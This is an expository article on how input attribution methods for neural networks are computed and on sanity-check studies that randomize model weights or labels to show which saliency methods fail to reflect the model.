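# How input attribution methods fail: insensitivity to the model, disagreement, and missed spurious correlations

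## What input attribution methods compute

An input attribution method scores each part of an input by how much it mattered to a trained machine-learning model's output. These parts, or features, are pixels in an image, words in a sentence, or columns such as age and income in a table of records. The scores for one prediction form an attribution map, which many papers call a saliency map or sensitivity map. For images, researchers usually show the scores as colours laid over the picture in a heat map.

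People want these maps for debugging models, finding shortcuts and justifying decisions. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) computed maps for a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target. Several atoms in one molecule had identical scores although they had different neighbours, because of a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs. The same paper found a shortcut in a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, where the word "charles" pushed the model towards "yes or no". *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Snow is a spurious signal because it predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful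 connection to the task. To justify a decision, a map over a photograph of the retina could show an eye specialist which lesions lay behind the model's grade for diabetic retinopathy, and the specialist might rely on it in a borderline case.

All three uses require the map's scores to reflect how the model works. If they reflect something else, the engineer repairs the wrong part and the specialist relies on the wrong lesion.

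Let $f$ be the model, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ the input, and $f(x)$ a single number, typically the score of one class. An attribution method returns $d$ scores $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$. Wang and colleagues point out that there are $d$ unknowns and only one prediction, so infinitely many lists of scores are possible without further requirements.

Many methods add two. The first is a baseline, a reference input $x'$ that stands for "feature absent", such as a black image or an average record. The second is completeness, the property that the scores sum to the model's output minus its output at the baseline:

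$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

If a classifier gives "fireboat" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph and 0.1 for a black image, the pixel scores must add up to 0.8. The methods differ in how they divide the 0.8 among the pixels. Some need the model's gradients, some need a modified gradient computation, and some only need to query the model many times.

### Methods that use gradients

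**Gradient saliency** is the oldest and cheapest of these:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The score is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes by a tiny amount. One backward pass through a neural network, the layer-by-layer computation from output to input also used in training, computes all $d$ of these derivatives. For a linear model, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$, the gradient is the list of weights. For a deep network, it gives the weights of the linear model that best approximates the network very close to $x$, but this approximation may be inaccurate further away.

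Gradient maps can keep the sign of each score or show only its absolute value. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that signs were informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black, but that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ordinary photographs. They suggest this is because a dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients where a white ball on a dark background has positive ones, though both are evidence for "ball". Most maps therefore have a signed version and an absolute version, and a test can give different results on the two.

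**Gradient times input** multiplies each derivative by the feature's value:

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The score is the amount feature $i$ would contribute to the output if the model were linear from the input down to zero. In a linear model, that contribution is $w_i x_i$, so the definition is natural. Smilkov and colleagues point out that, oddly, a pixel with value 0 always scores 0. If 0 encodes black, the map for a black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball, even when the classifier correctly recognises it.

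Both methods fail when the model's output has levelled off, which is called saturation. Sundararajan and colleagues use a model with one feature, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though the feature caused the entire rise in output.

**Integrated Gradients**, the method those authors proposed, deals with saturation by collecting gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the input:

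$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

The score is the difference between feature $i$'s value and its baseline value, times the average gradient along the straight line. In the example, with the baseline $x' = 0$, the line runs from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying this by the difference of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals $f(2) - f(0)$, as completeness requires.

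On a real network, people approximate the integral, usually by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5% of the integral, though a translation network took 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the scores add up to roughly the right total and using more points if they do not.

That check catches little besides numerical error, because very different maps can have the same correct total. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give a small example, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$. Integrated Gradients scores the two features 1/2 each from the baseline $(0, 0)$, but 0 and 1 from the baseline $(1, 0)$. Both totals are 1. The black ball problem also arises here, since with a black baseline the factor $x_i - x_i'$ is zero on every black pixel, however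 the model uses that pixel.

Sundararajan and colleagues derived their formula from axioms, properties they thought any attribution method should have, and argued that only their formula satisfies them all. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offer four new sets of axioms that do uniquely determine the method within a stated class.

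**SmoothGrad** addresses a different nuisance, the speckled look of raw gradient maps. It averages the maps of $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\phi = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $\nabla f$ is the list of all $d$ derivatives and $\varepsilon_k$ is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each score is the average sensitivity of the output to feature $i$ over a small neighbourhood of the input. Smilkov and colleagues showed that the derivatives for a single pixel can change sharply between two images that look the same to a person, and conjectured that these changes cause the speckle. They found that noise of 10 to 20% of the pixel range worked well and that using more than 50 copies made little difference. The same averaging also works with other methods, including Integrated Gradients.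 Sarpong and Commey write the formula with absolute values inside the average. Their version is not the gradient of any smoothed model, whereas the signed average is the exact gradient of one.

**Grad-CAM** scores regions instead of pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, which process an image through layers of small sliding filters; each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid that records where in the image its pattern occurs. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer and compute

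$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Big(0, \; \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

where $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. The weight $\alpha_k$ is the average gradient of the class score with respect to map $k$, and $L$ highlights the places where the patterns that favour the class occur. The maximum with zero discards regions that count against it. On the older networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the result is a grid of only 14 by 14 cells, which they enlarge to the size of the image. Grad-CAM does not satisfy completeness for pixels, and its coarseness means it can point to the cat but not to the stripes.

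### Methods that change the backward pass

Modified backpropagation methods also send a signal from the output back to the input, but they use a different rule, usually for how the signal passes through ReLUs. ReLUs are units found throughout these networks that leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

Write $a$ for the value a ReLU put out on the way forward, and $R$ for the signal that reaches it from above on the way back. Ordinary backpropagation passes $R$ down if $a$ was positive and blocks it otherwise. **Guided Backpropagation** adds a second condition:

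$$R_{\text{below}} = \mathbf{1}[a > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R > 0] \cdot R$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 if not. The map is the gradient with every negative signal set to zero at every ReLU. The resulting images are very sharp, but Wang and colleagues point out that the method cannot identify negative influences on the output.

There was an early sign of a second cost. Selvaraju and colleagues ran Guided Backpropagation on a photograph of a cat and a dog, and the map for "tiger cat" was nearly identical to the map for "boxer". Grad-CAM kept the two animals apart but blurred them. Their remedy was **Guided Grad-CAM**, which multiplies the two maps point by point after enlarging the coarse one:

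$$\phi_{\text{Guided Grad-CAM}} = \phi_{\text{Grad-CAM}} \odot \phi_{\text{Guided Backpropagation}}$$

It shows the fine detail of Guided Backpropagation inside the region that Grad-CAM has marked.

**Layer-wise relevance propagation**, or LRP, drops gradients as the thing it sends backward. It starts with the output $f(x)$ as a stock of "relevance" and shares that stock out, one layer at a time. In the basic rule, unit $i$ in the lower layer receives

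$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}} \, R_j$$

where $x_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight that connects it to unit $j$ above. Each unit above divides its relevance among the units below in proportion to what they fed into it. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the scores at the input sum to $f(x)$. This is completeness with the baseline output taken as zero. Because the denominator can come close to zero, a common variant, ε-LRP, adds a small constant to it. Other variants treat positive contributions more generously, and practitioners often mix rules across layers, so "LRP" covers a family of maps. On a ReLU network with no constant terms, ε-LRP turns out to be the same thing as gradient times input, apart from that small constant.

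DeepLIFT is a closely related method. It works backward through the network, assigning scores based on the difference between each unit's activation and its activation at a baseline input $x'$. The scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$.

An ordinary gradient depends only on the function the network computes, but methods that change the backward pass lose this guarantee. Sundararajan and colleagues built two small networks that give the same output for every input, and LRP and DeepLIFT each returned different maps for the two.

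### Methods that query the model many times

The last group of methods switches features off in various combinations and records how the output changes, without using the model's internals. These methods work on any model, including those without gradients, such as decision trees. They require many model runs per map, and someone has to decide what "off" means.

**LIME** fits a simple model to the complicated one in the vicinity of a single input. For an image, it first divides the picture into patches of similar pixels. It then makes many copies in which some patches keep their content and others hold an average of the neighbouring pixels, and it runs the model on each copy. A list $z$ of ones and zeros records which patches were on. Finally it fits a linear function $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$ to the results:

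$$\min_{g} \; \sum_{z} \pi(z) \, \big[f(x_z) - g(z)\big]^2 + \Omega(g)$$

where $x_z$ is the altered copy. The weight $\pi(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the original, and $\Omega(g)$ is a penalty on complexity that keeps the number of patches with non-zero scores small. The score of a patch is its coefficient: roughly, how much the output rises, on average over the sampled copies, when that patch is on. With text, the patches are words.

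**SHAP** comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and rests on a result from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the winnings of a team among its members when the value of each member depends on who else is playing. SHAP treats features as the players and the prediction as the winnings. It needs a value function $v(S)$, a rule that says what the model outputs when only the features in the set $S$ are known. The score of feature $i$ is then

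$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \, \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features and $|S|$ the number of features in $S$. In words: reveal the features one at a time in a random order, note how much the output moves when feature $i$ appears, and average over all orders.

Suppose a lender's model predicts a 20% risk of default for an applicant given her income and age, 14% given only her income, 10% given only her age, and 10% given neither. If income is added first, it raises the prediction by 4 points, and age then raises it by 6. If age is added first, the prediction doesn't change, and income then raises it by 10. Averaging over the two orders gives 7 points for income and 3 for age. These sum to the 10-point difference between the prediction given both and the prediction given neither, so completeness holds,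 with the latter as the baseline output.

A trained model needs a value for every input, so it cannot be run "knowing only her income", and the user has to construct $v(S)$. One option is to set the missing features to a fixed baseline. A second is to fill them in with values from randomly chosen other people and average the outputs, but this may produce impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of work experience. A third option averages only over people who share the applicant's known features, which avoids such combinations but requires an estimate of how all the features depend on each other. The second and third options agree if the features are statistically independent but generally differ if they correlate. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the third option, then assume independence to make it computable and in effect use the second.

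Cost is the other difficulty. The formula runs over every subset of features, and 20 features already have more than a million. **KernelSHAP** replaces the sum with a regression of the same form as LIME's. It drops the penalty, uses $v(z)$ as the target, where $v(z)$ is the value of the set of features that $z$ marks as on, and fixes the weights at

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|z|} \, |z| \, (d - |z|)}$$

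where $|z|$ is the number of features that are on. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, and with every possible $z$ in the regression, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. With four features, a combination that has one or three of them on gets weight 1/4 and one that has two on gets 1/8, so the nearly empty and nearly full combinations count most. For none on and all on the weight is infinite. This forces the fit to be exact at those two points, which is completeness again. In practice KernelSHAP samples some of the combinations and the scores are estimates. LIME's own weights are a matter of judgement and do not in general yield Shapley values.

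These methods can give different scores even for a linear model, whose computation is fully visible. Take a feature with weight 2 and value 5, whose average in the data is 3. Gradient saliency gives it a score of 2. Gradient times input gives it 10, and so does Integrated Gradients from a zero baseline. SHAP with independent features gives it $2 \times (5 - 3) = 4$. All of these scores are calculated correctly, and they differ because the methods measure different quantities.

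### Why a map is hard to check

Faithfulness, the degree to which the scores reflect what the model's output depends on, is what matters for debugging or justifying a decision. It is easy to confuse with plausibility, the degree to which the map looks right to a person. Because the wolf classifier relies on snow, a faithful map highlights the snow, even though this looks wrong to a person. A more plausible map that highlights the wolf's face would hide the classifier's reliance on snow.

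Nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary trained network, because engineers can't say how its output depends on each of a hundred thousand pixels. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged this and judged maps by eye, checking whether the highlights fell on the object and whether they moved when the class of interest changed. This is a weak test, because the output of a plain edge detector can look like an attribution map. Selvaraju and colleagues made the comparison quantitative by checking Grad-CAM against boxes that people had drawn around objects, but this still largely measures plausibility. A faithful map of the wolf classifier would fail the test because it would highlight the snow instead of the wolf.

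A more promising test is to alter the pixels with the highest scores and measure how far the output falls, but the output may fall only because an image with hundreds of scrambled pixels is unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that no empirical test they could think of distinguished the effects of the altered image from faults in the model or faults in the attribution method, so they turned to axioms.

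Later researchers developed tests that don't require already knowing the correct map for a prediction. They can scramble the model's weights or training labels and check whether the map changes as it should. They can run several methods on the same prediction and measure how closely the maps agree. They can also create a case where the answer is known, by training a model on data with an artificial shortcut, confirming that the model uses it, and checking whether the map highlights it.

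The first two approaches need a measure of how alike two maps are. The most common is Spearman's rank correlation. It replaces each score by its position in the ordering from lowest to highest and then correlates the positions. With $d$ features and no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i \delta_i^2}{d(d^2 - 1)}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two positions of feature $i$. The result is 1 if both maps order the features identically, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The choice between signed and absolute scores matters a great deal here. Flip every sign in a map and compare the result with the original: the rank correlation is −1 on signed scores and 1 on absolute scores.

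Rank correlation does not account for how pixels are arranged, so for images researchers also use the structural similarity index (SSIM). It slides a small window over both maps and compares average brightness, contrast and local pattern at each position. Identical images score 1. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) calibrated both measures by comparing the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise. The average SSIM was 0.00027, and the average rank correlation on absolute scores was 0.00032. A value well above zero therefore means that two maps share some structure, which may have nothing to do with the model.

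## The randomization tests and which methods failed them

A network stores what it has learned in its weights. If random numbers replace the weights, the network can no longer classify images, so a map that explains its output should change. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this idea. The model randomization test compares the maps from a trained model with those from the same model after some or all of its weights are randomized. The label randomization test compares the maps from a model trained on true labels with those from a model trained on shuffled labels.

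A linear model's gradient map is its list of weights, so new weights always give new scores. For a deep network and a more complicated method, an experiment is needed to find out whether the scores change.

### Random weights

One of the networks that Adebayo and colleagues tested was Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs. They scrambled it from the output layer downward, which they call cascading randomization:

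1. Compute the map for a photograph with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random numbers and compute the map for the same photograph again.
3. Randomize the next block of layers as well, recompute the map, and carry on until all 17 blocks are random.
4. Compare the map from each stage with the original.

After the first stage, the lower layers still detect the same edges and textures, but the network combines them into class scores at random, so the score for "bird" no longer has anything to do with birds. After the last stage, nothing the network learned is left.

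In a second procedure, independent randomization, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in all the others, to find out which layers each map depends on. They also tested two smaller networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes). They drew the random weights from a normal distribution with its tails cut off, and got the same results with a uniform distribution.

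Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between two maps in four ways: signed rank correlation, absolute rank correlation, SSIM, and the correlation between the maps' histograms of oriented gradients (HOG). These histograms record how strongly the brightness changes in each direction within each small square of a map, so two maps with the same outlines have a high HOG correlation. Adebayo and colleagues set no passing threshold for any of the measures and instead judged from the curves and the pictures.

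Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM maps changed when layers were randomized. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly changed on any of the networks or datasets, however many layers were random. For example, one network estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. Its Guided Backpropagation map is virtually indistinguishable from the one produced with completely random weights, so a radiologist could not tell from the map whether the network had been trained.

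Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did well on one measure and badly on the others. In their maps of a junco, a small songbird, the shape of the bird was still visible after several blocks of randomization, and the absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG correlation reflected this resemblance. The signed rank correlation, however, fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both can happen together because a pixel with a large score tends to keep a large score while its sign becomes a matter of chance. A pixel on the bird's wing that scored +9 might now score −8, while a pixel in the background still scores close to 0. (Both methods multiply by a quantity that comes from the image itself, which scrambling the weights leaves alone.)

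Whether this counts as a failure depends on how a person reads the map. The signs show which pixels count for "junco" and which count against it, and the scrambled network's signs are unrelated to the original's. But a heat map of absolute values shows the same bird for both networks, so a person who looks only at that can't tell a trained network from a random one.

The evidence that Grad-CAM passed is also mixed. Its SSIM curve stayed at the top of the plot, close to those of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, so the judgement that it passed is based on the other measures and on how the maps looked.

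Independent randomization gave similar results. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed whichever layer was randomized, and those from Integrated Gradients and gradient times input again kept the visible structure of the image.

### Shuffled labels

A network with random weights is an unusual thing to explain because it has learned nothing. The label randomization test instead compares two trained networks. Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labeled "7", and trained a network until it gave more than 95% of the training images their shuffled label. The shuffled labels had nothing to do with the pictures, so the network could only memorize them, and it did no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compared this network's maps for a set of test images with those of a network trained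 on the true labels. They did this on MNIST and Fashion MNIST with both of the smaller networks.

Suppose a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produces the same attribution maps as one trained on the real diagnoses. Then the maps explain nothing about how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

Gradient saliency and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps broke up into more disconnected regions. Guided Backpropagation visibly changed this time, but its map of a handwritten 0 still gave positive scores to most of the digit, so a person would probably have found it reasonable. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in their signs, and the shape of the digit remained clear. Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could easily mistake these maps for legitimate ones, even though the network had memorized random labels. The effect was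 strongest on MNIST, where the background pixels are zero.

### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks the places in an image where brightness changes sharply. It uses no model or training data, so its output is the same whatever network someone wants to explain. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output for three photographs with the attribution maps for Inception v3, and some looked strikingly alike. They also measured the similarity with SSIM and HOG. Guided Backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most similar to the edge detector's output, and they were also the least sensitive to randomization.

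They then multiplied a photograph by the edge detector's output, which sets everything except the edges to zero, and computed maps for the result. The Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked much like those for the full photograph, so most of what a viewer sees in them must come from the edges.

A map that looks like an edge detector's output could still be faithful, because the network might rely on outlines. But the resemblance undermines a common argument for trusting a map, that it traces the object neatly, since an edge detector does that for any picture with a clear object in it. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird and knows that the network classified the image as "junco" will tend to assume that the outline was the reason, which Adebayo and colleagues describe as confirmation bias.

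### What a failure rules out

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" draws a narrower conclusion than people often attribute to it. Every attribution method has invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that leave its maps the same. The paper argues that if an invariance is incompatible with a task, the user can safely reject the method for that task. Debugging looks for faults in what the weights do, so a method whose maps don't depend on the weights can't help with it. Likewise, a method whose maps don't depend on the labels can't explain the relation between inputs and labels that the model learned. The paper leaves open that a failing method might be useful where knowledge of the architecture alone is enough, and it is not intended as a verdict on existing methods.

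Passing the tests establishes much less than failing them. Sarpong and Commey call the tests necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be uninformative for the task. For example, a program could seed a random number generator with the network's weights and return the random numbers as scores. It would pass both tests because its maps would change completely whenever the weights changed, but the maps would be meaningless.

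Critics have also disputed that failing the test shows a method is insensitive to the model's weights. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), for example, argues that a map can stay similar after randomization for other reasons.

### Chest X-rays

The only medical image in the 2018 paper was the bone X-ray. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) applied cascading randomization to networks that detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and pneumonia in chest X-rays. It tested eight methods: gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM and XRAI, which builds on Integrated Gradients and scores whole regions.

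Unlike Adebayo and colleagues, they set a pass mark. For each method, they averaged the SSIM of 50 random pairs of maps from the trained network. A method passed if the SSIM between its original map and the map from the fully scrambled network was below this average, meaning that scrambling the network changed the map more than switching to a different X-ray typically did. This standard is easier to meet than a comparison with noise would be, because chest X-rays look alike and so do their maps, which puts the pass mark well above zero.

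On pneumothorax, five of the eight methods failed: gradient saliency, SmoothGrad, both versions of Integrated Gradients, and XRAI. On pneumonia, only Integrated Gradients and XRAI failed. Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM passed on both.

Gradient saliency failed one test and Guided Backpropagation passed two, which is nearly the reverse of the 2018 result. Narrow margins explain some of this. On pneumothorax, gradient saliency failed with an SSIM of 0.250 against a pass mark of 0.239, and Guided Backpropagation passed with 0.355 against 0.359. The reported spread around these averages is 0.046 for gradient saliency and 0.076 for Guided Backpropagation, so either result could easily have been reversed. Guided Backpropagation also stayed above its pass mark until the last remaining layer was randomized. XRAI failed by much wider margins, with 0.814 against 0.631 and 0.723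 against 0.646.

XRAI was also the best of the eight methods at marking the diseased area. Arun and colleagues measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when a map marks exactly the pixels that belong to the abnormality. XRAI scored 0.224 on pneumothorax and 0.519 on pneumonia. A single average mask, used for every patient, already scored 0.142 and 0.465. A doctor choosing a method by how well its maps match the lesions would have chosen XRAI, even though its maps depended on the trained weights about as little as any method's did.

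On pneumonia, SmoothGrad's maps from the random network marked the diseased area better than its maps from the trained one. On pneumothorax (collapsed lung), its maps from the trained and random networks were more alike (SSIM 0.565) than its maps from two separately trained networks of the same design (0.176). This makes it hard to see how the maps could reflect what a network learned about pneumothorax.

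### Object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names the object, so attribution methods have several outputs to explain, including the position of each side of the box. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and the SmoothGrad version of each on three detectors. They took 15 sampled detections and scored the maps from the randomized detectors on six visual criteria, such as whether a map acted as an edge detector and whether its texture had changed. Higher scores mean more sensitivity to the weights.

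The scores depended more on the detector than on the method. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, the most recent detector, and 5 on SSD, an older one. On Faster R-CNN, the two versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5 and the two versions of Guided Backpropagation scored 1.

Guided Backpropagation differs from an ordinary gradient only at ReLUs. EfficientDet-D0 has none, so on that network the method computes the ordinary gradient. The finding that Guided Backpropagation fails the randomization tests therefore applies only to networks with ReLUs. On Faster R-CNN, the maps had a checkerboard pattern when the weights were random, and this pattern also raised the SSIM.

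Padmanabhan and colleagues' overall verdict is unclear. They write in one place that all the methods pass the model randomization test and in another that Faster R-CNN fails it. They conclude that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both this test and the label test, but they ran the label test only on SSD. In that test, on sonar images of marine debris, they gave the training objects random class labels and added noise to the box coordinates, and no method failed. They used 15 detections and scored the results by eye, so their findings are best read as a warning against assuming that a verdict on one architecture holds for another.

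### SHAP and LIME

Adebayo and colleagues did not include SHAP or LIME in their main 2018 test and cited both only as related work. The claim that "saliency methods failed the sanity checks" therefore needs other evidence if it is meant to include SHAP.

*Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) reports the rank correlation between attribution maps before and after random numbers replaced the weights of the last layer. SHAP had the lowest correlation of the seven methods, 0.11, compared with 0.30 for both gradient saliency and Integrated Gradients. Leaving out one feature at a time and recording the change in output had the highest, 0.49. This is a good result for SHAP, because a low correlation means the maps changed when the weights did, but the test randomized only one layer.

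LIME returns a list of weights for any classifier, trained or not, and one such list may look reasonable by accident. *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020) points this out for a version of LIME that scores the components of a piece of music, and therefore tested it on ten untrained networks with a snippet from every test song. The scores behaved randomly across all of these, as they should. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), which proposes a Shapley-based method, found that the explanations from every method it compared lost their structure when all the weights of a small network were random. This test used synthetic pictures and relied on visual judgement.

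The most detailed figures come from *Playing the Network Backward* (May 2026), which computed maps for 565 ImageNet photographs on two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, which cuts the picture into patches and combines information across them. It then replaced the weights of all convolutional and linear layers with random numbers, with some exceptions on the transformer. The last column of the table gives the average absolute rank correlation for VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, in that order. The other columns give the outcomes of the 2018 tests and of the chest X-ray tests, with pneumothorax first. A dash means no stated result.

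| Method | Random weights, 2018 | Shuffled labels, 2018 | Chest X-rays, random weights, 2020 | Random weights, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | changed | changed | fail, pass | 0.01, 0.15, 0.00 |
| SmoothGrad | – | changed | fail, pass | 0.08, 0.23, 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | changed, except on SSIM | changed | pass, pass | −0.01, 0.02, – |
| Guided Backpropagation | hardly changed | changed, still looked plausible | pass, pass | – |
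| Guided Grad-CAM | hardly changed | fail | pass, pass | – |
| Integrated Gradients | look kept, signs lost | look kept, signs changed | fail, fail | 0.21, 0.28, 0.27 |
| Gradient times input | look kept, signs lost | look kept, signs changed | – | – |
| LIME | – | – | – | 0.26, blank map, 0.25 |
| KernelSHAP | – | – | – | 0.08, blank map, 0.13 |

On rank correlation, KernelSHAP does better than Integrated Gradients on both networks where the two can be compared, and LIME does about as well as Integrated Gradients. But LIME and KernelSHAP look worst on HOG correlation, at about 0.86 on both VGG-16 and the transformer, far above any other method. Both methods score patches that depend only on the photograph, with borders that follow its edges. When the weights change, the patches get new scores but keep their borders, so a person who glances at the map still sees a familiar shape, as with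 the edge detector.

The blank maps on ResNet-50 are correct. With random weights, the network's output no longer depended on which patches were on, so every patch should get the same score. *Playing the Network Backward* counts the similarity for these maps as 0 by convention.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which the table leaves out, kept more of the ranking on VGG-16 than any other method, with a rank correlation of 0.34 for ε-LRP. SplitLRP, a newer related method, did far worse. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), which introduced it, randomized the weights in the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16 and found that SplitLRP's maps hardly changed, with a signed rank correlation of about 1.00 and a HOG correlation of about 0.99. Switching to signed scores therefore does not improve SplitLRP's result, although it improved that of Integrated Gradients in 2018.

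### Transformers

The networks tested in 2018 were convolutional or fully connected, but much of the field now uses transformers. The tests of transformers described here all used image classifiers, so they don't show how attribution methods would perform on language models.

The results for ViT-B/16 follow the older pattern. Gradient saliency and SmoothGrad dropped to about zero, while Integrated Gradients kept a similarity of 0.27. The method that *Playing the Network Backward* proposes had the highest value, 0.45. The randomization left the normalization layers and the weights that determine which patches draw on which others at their trained values, so some of the remaining similarity may come from what the network had learned.

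The apparent result depends heavily on the measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a small test on 28 images with four measures, including cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps are proportional. RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image and records the output, had a cosine similarity of 0.999 after full randomization, which looks like total failure. But its rank correlation was −0.08, and the overlap between the most important tenth of the patches in each map was 0.096, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The RISE maps were so smooth that their cosine similarity was high however the patches were ranked. The paper calls Integrated Gradients the most clearly sensitive to the weights on all four measures, but its numbers support this only for cosine similarity and one other measure. The overlap for Integrated Gradients was 0.225, more than twice the chance level and well above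 that of RISE, which indicates less sensitivity to the weights on that measure.

Several methods use the transformer's attention weights, which record how strongly each patch draws on every other patch. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomizes the attention layers of a small transformer from the top down and shows that its own method's maps degrade. The evidence is only visual, without similarity scores.

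LeGrad, which combines attention weights with gradients, failed when only the last block of the network was randomized. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, published in September 2026, tested it on networks that diagnose cattle from photographs. Randomizing the last block changed the predicted disease class in between a third and two thirds of the images, but the LeGrad maps kept a correlation above 0.93 with the originals, so a vet would often have received a different diagnosis with nearly the same map to explain it. The maps did change once the whole network was randomized, so they depend on the weights in general but hardly at all on the block that matters most for the final answer. The study also tested maps that multiply gradients by activations. Their correlation with the originals fell close to zero when the output layer was randomized, so the study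 used them for its illustrations instead of LeGrad, but cautioned that no veterinary specialist had checked whether they mark the lesions.

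## Why some attribution maps barely change when the model does

Randomizing the weights changes what a network computes, so any similarity between the maps before and after must come from something that randomization doesn't change. For gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, this is the input, which both methods multiply into their scores. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) drop negative signals during the backward pass, which can reproduce the image or erase the difference between classes. Convolution also contributes to the similarity, because even an untrained filter responds differently at an edge than in a flat area.

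### Multiplying by the input

In gradient times input, random weights change the derivative but not the feature value that multiplies it. A linear model of four pixels, two black and two white, shows how much this matters:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained weights | 0.5 | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Random weights | −1 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 1.2 |
| Scores, trained model | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
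| Scores, random model | 0 | 0 | −0.7 | 1.2 |

The two sets of weights have little in common, with a rank correlation of about −0.63 on absolute values. Multiplying the weights by the input raises this correlation to about 0.94, because the black pixels score 0 in both maps and this agreement outweighs the differences in the other pixels. On signed scores the rank correlation is −1, because the only two pixels with non-zero scores both changed sign.

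In a large image, about half the signs would change, and the signed correlation would be close to 0. The absolute correlation would stay high. If a fraction $p$ of the pixels are zero, the rest share one value, and the two sets of weights are unrelated, it averages

$$\rho_{\text{abs}} = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}$$

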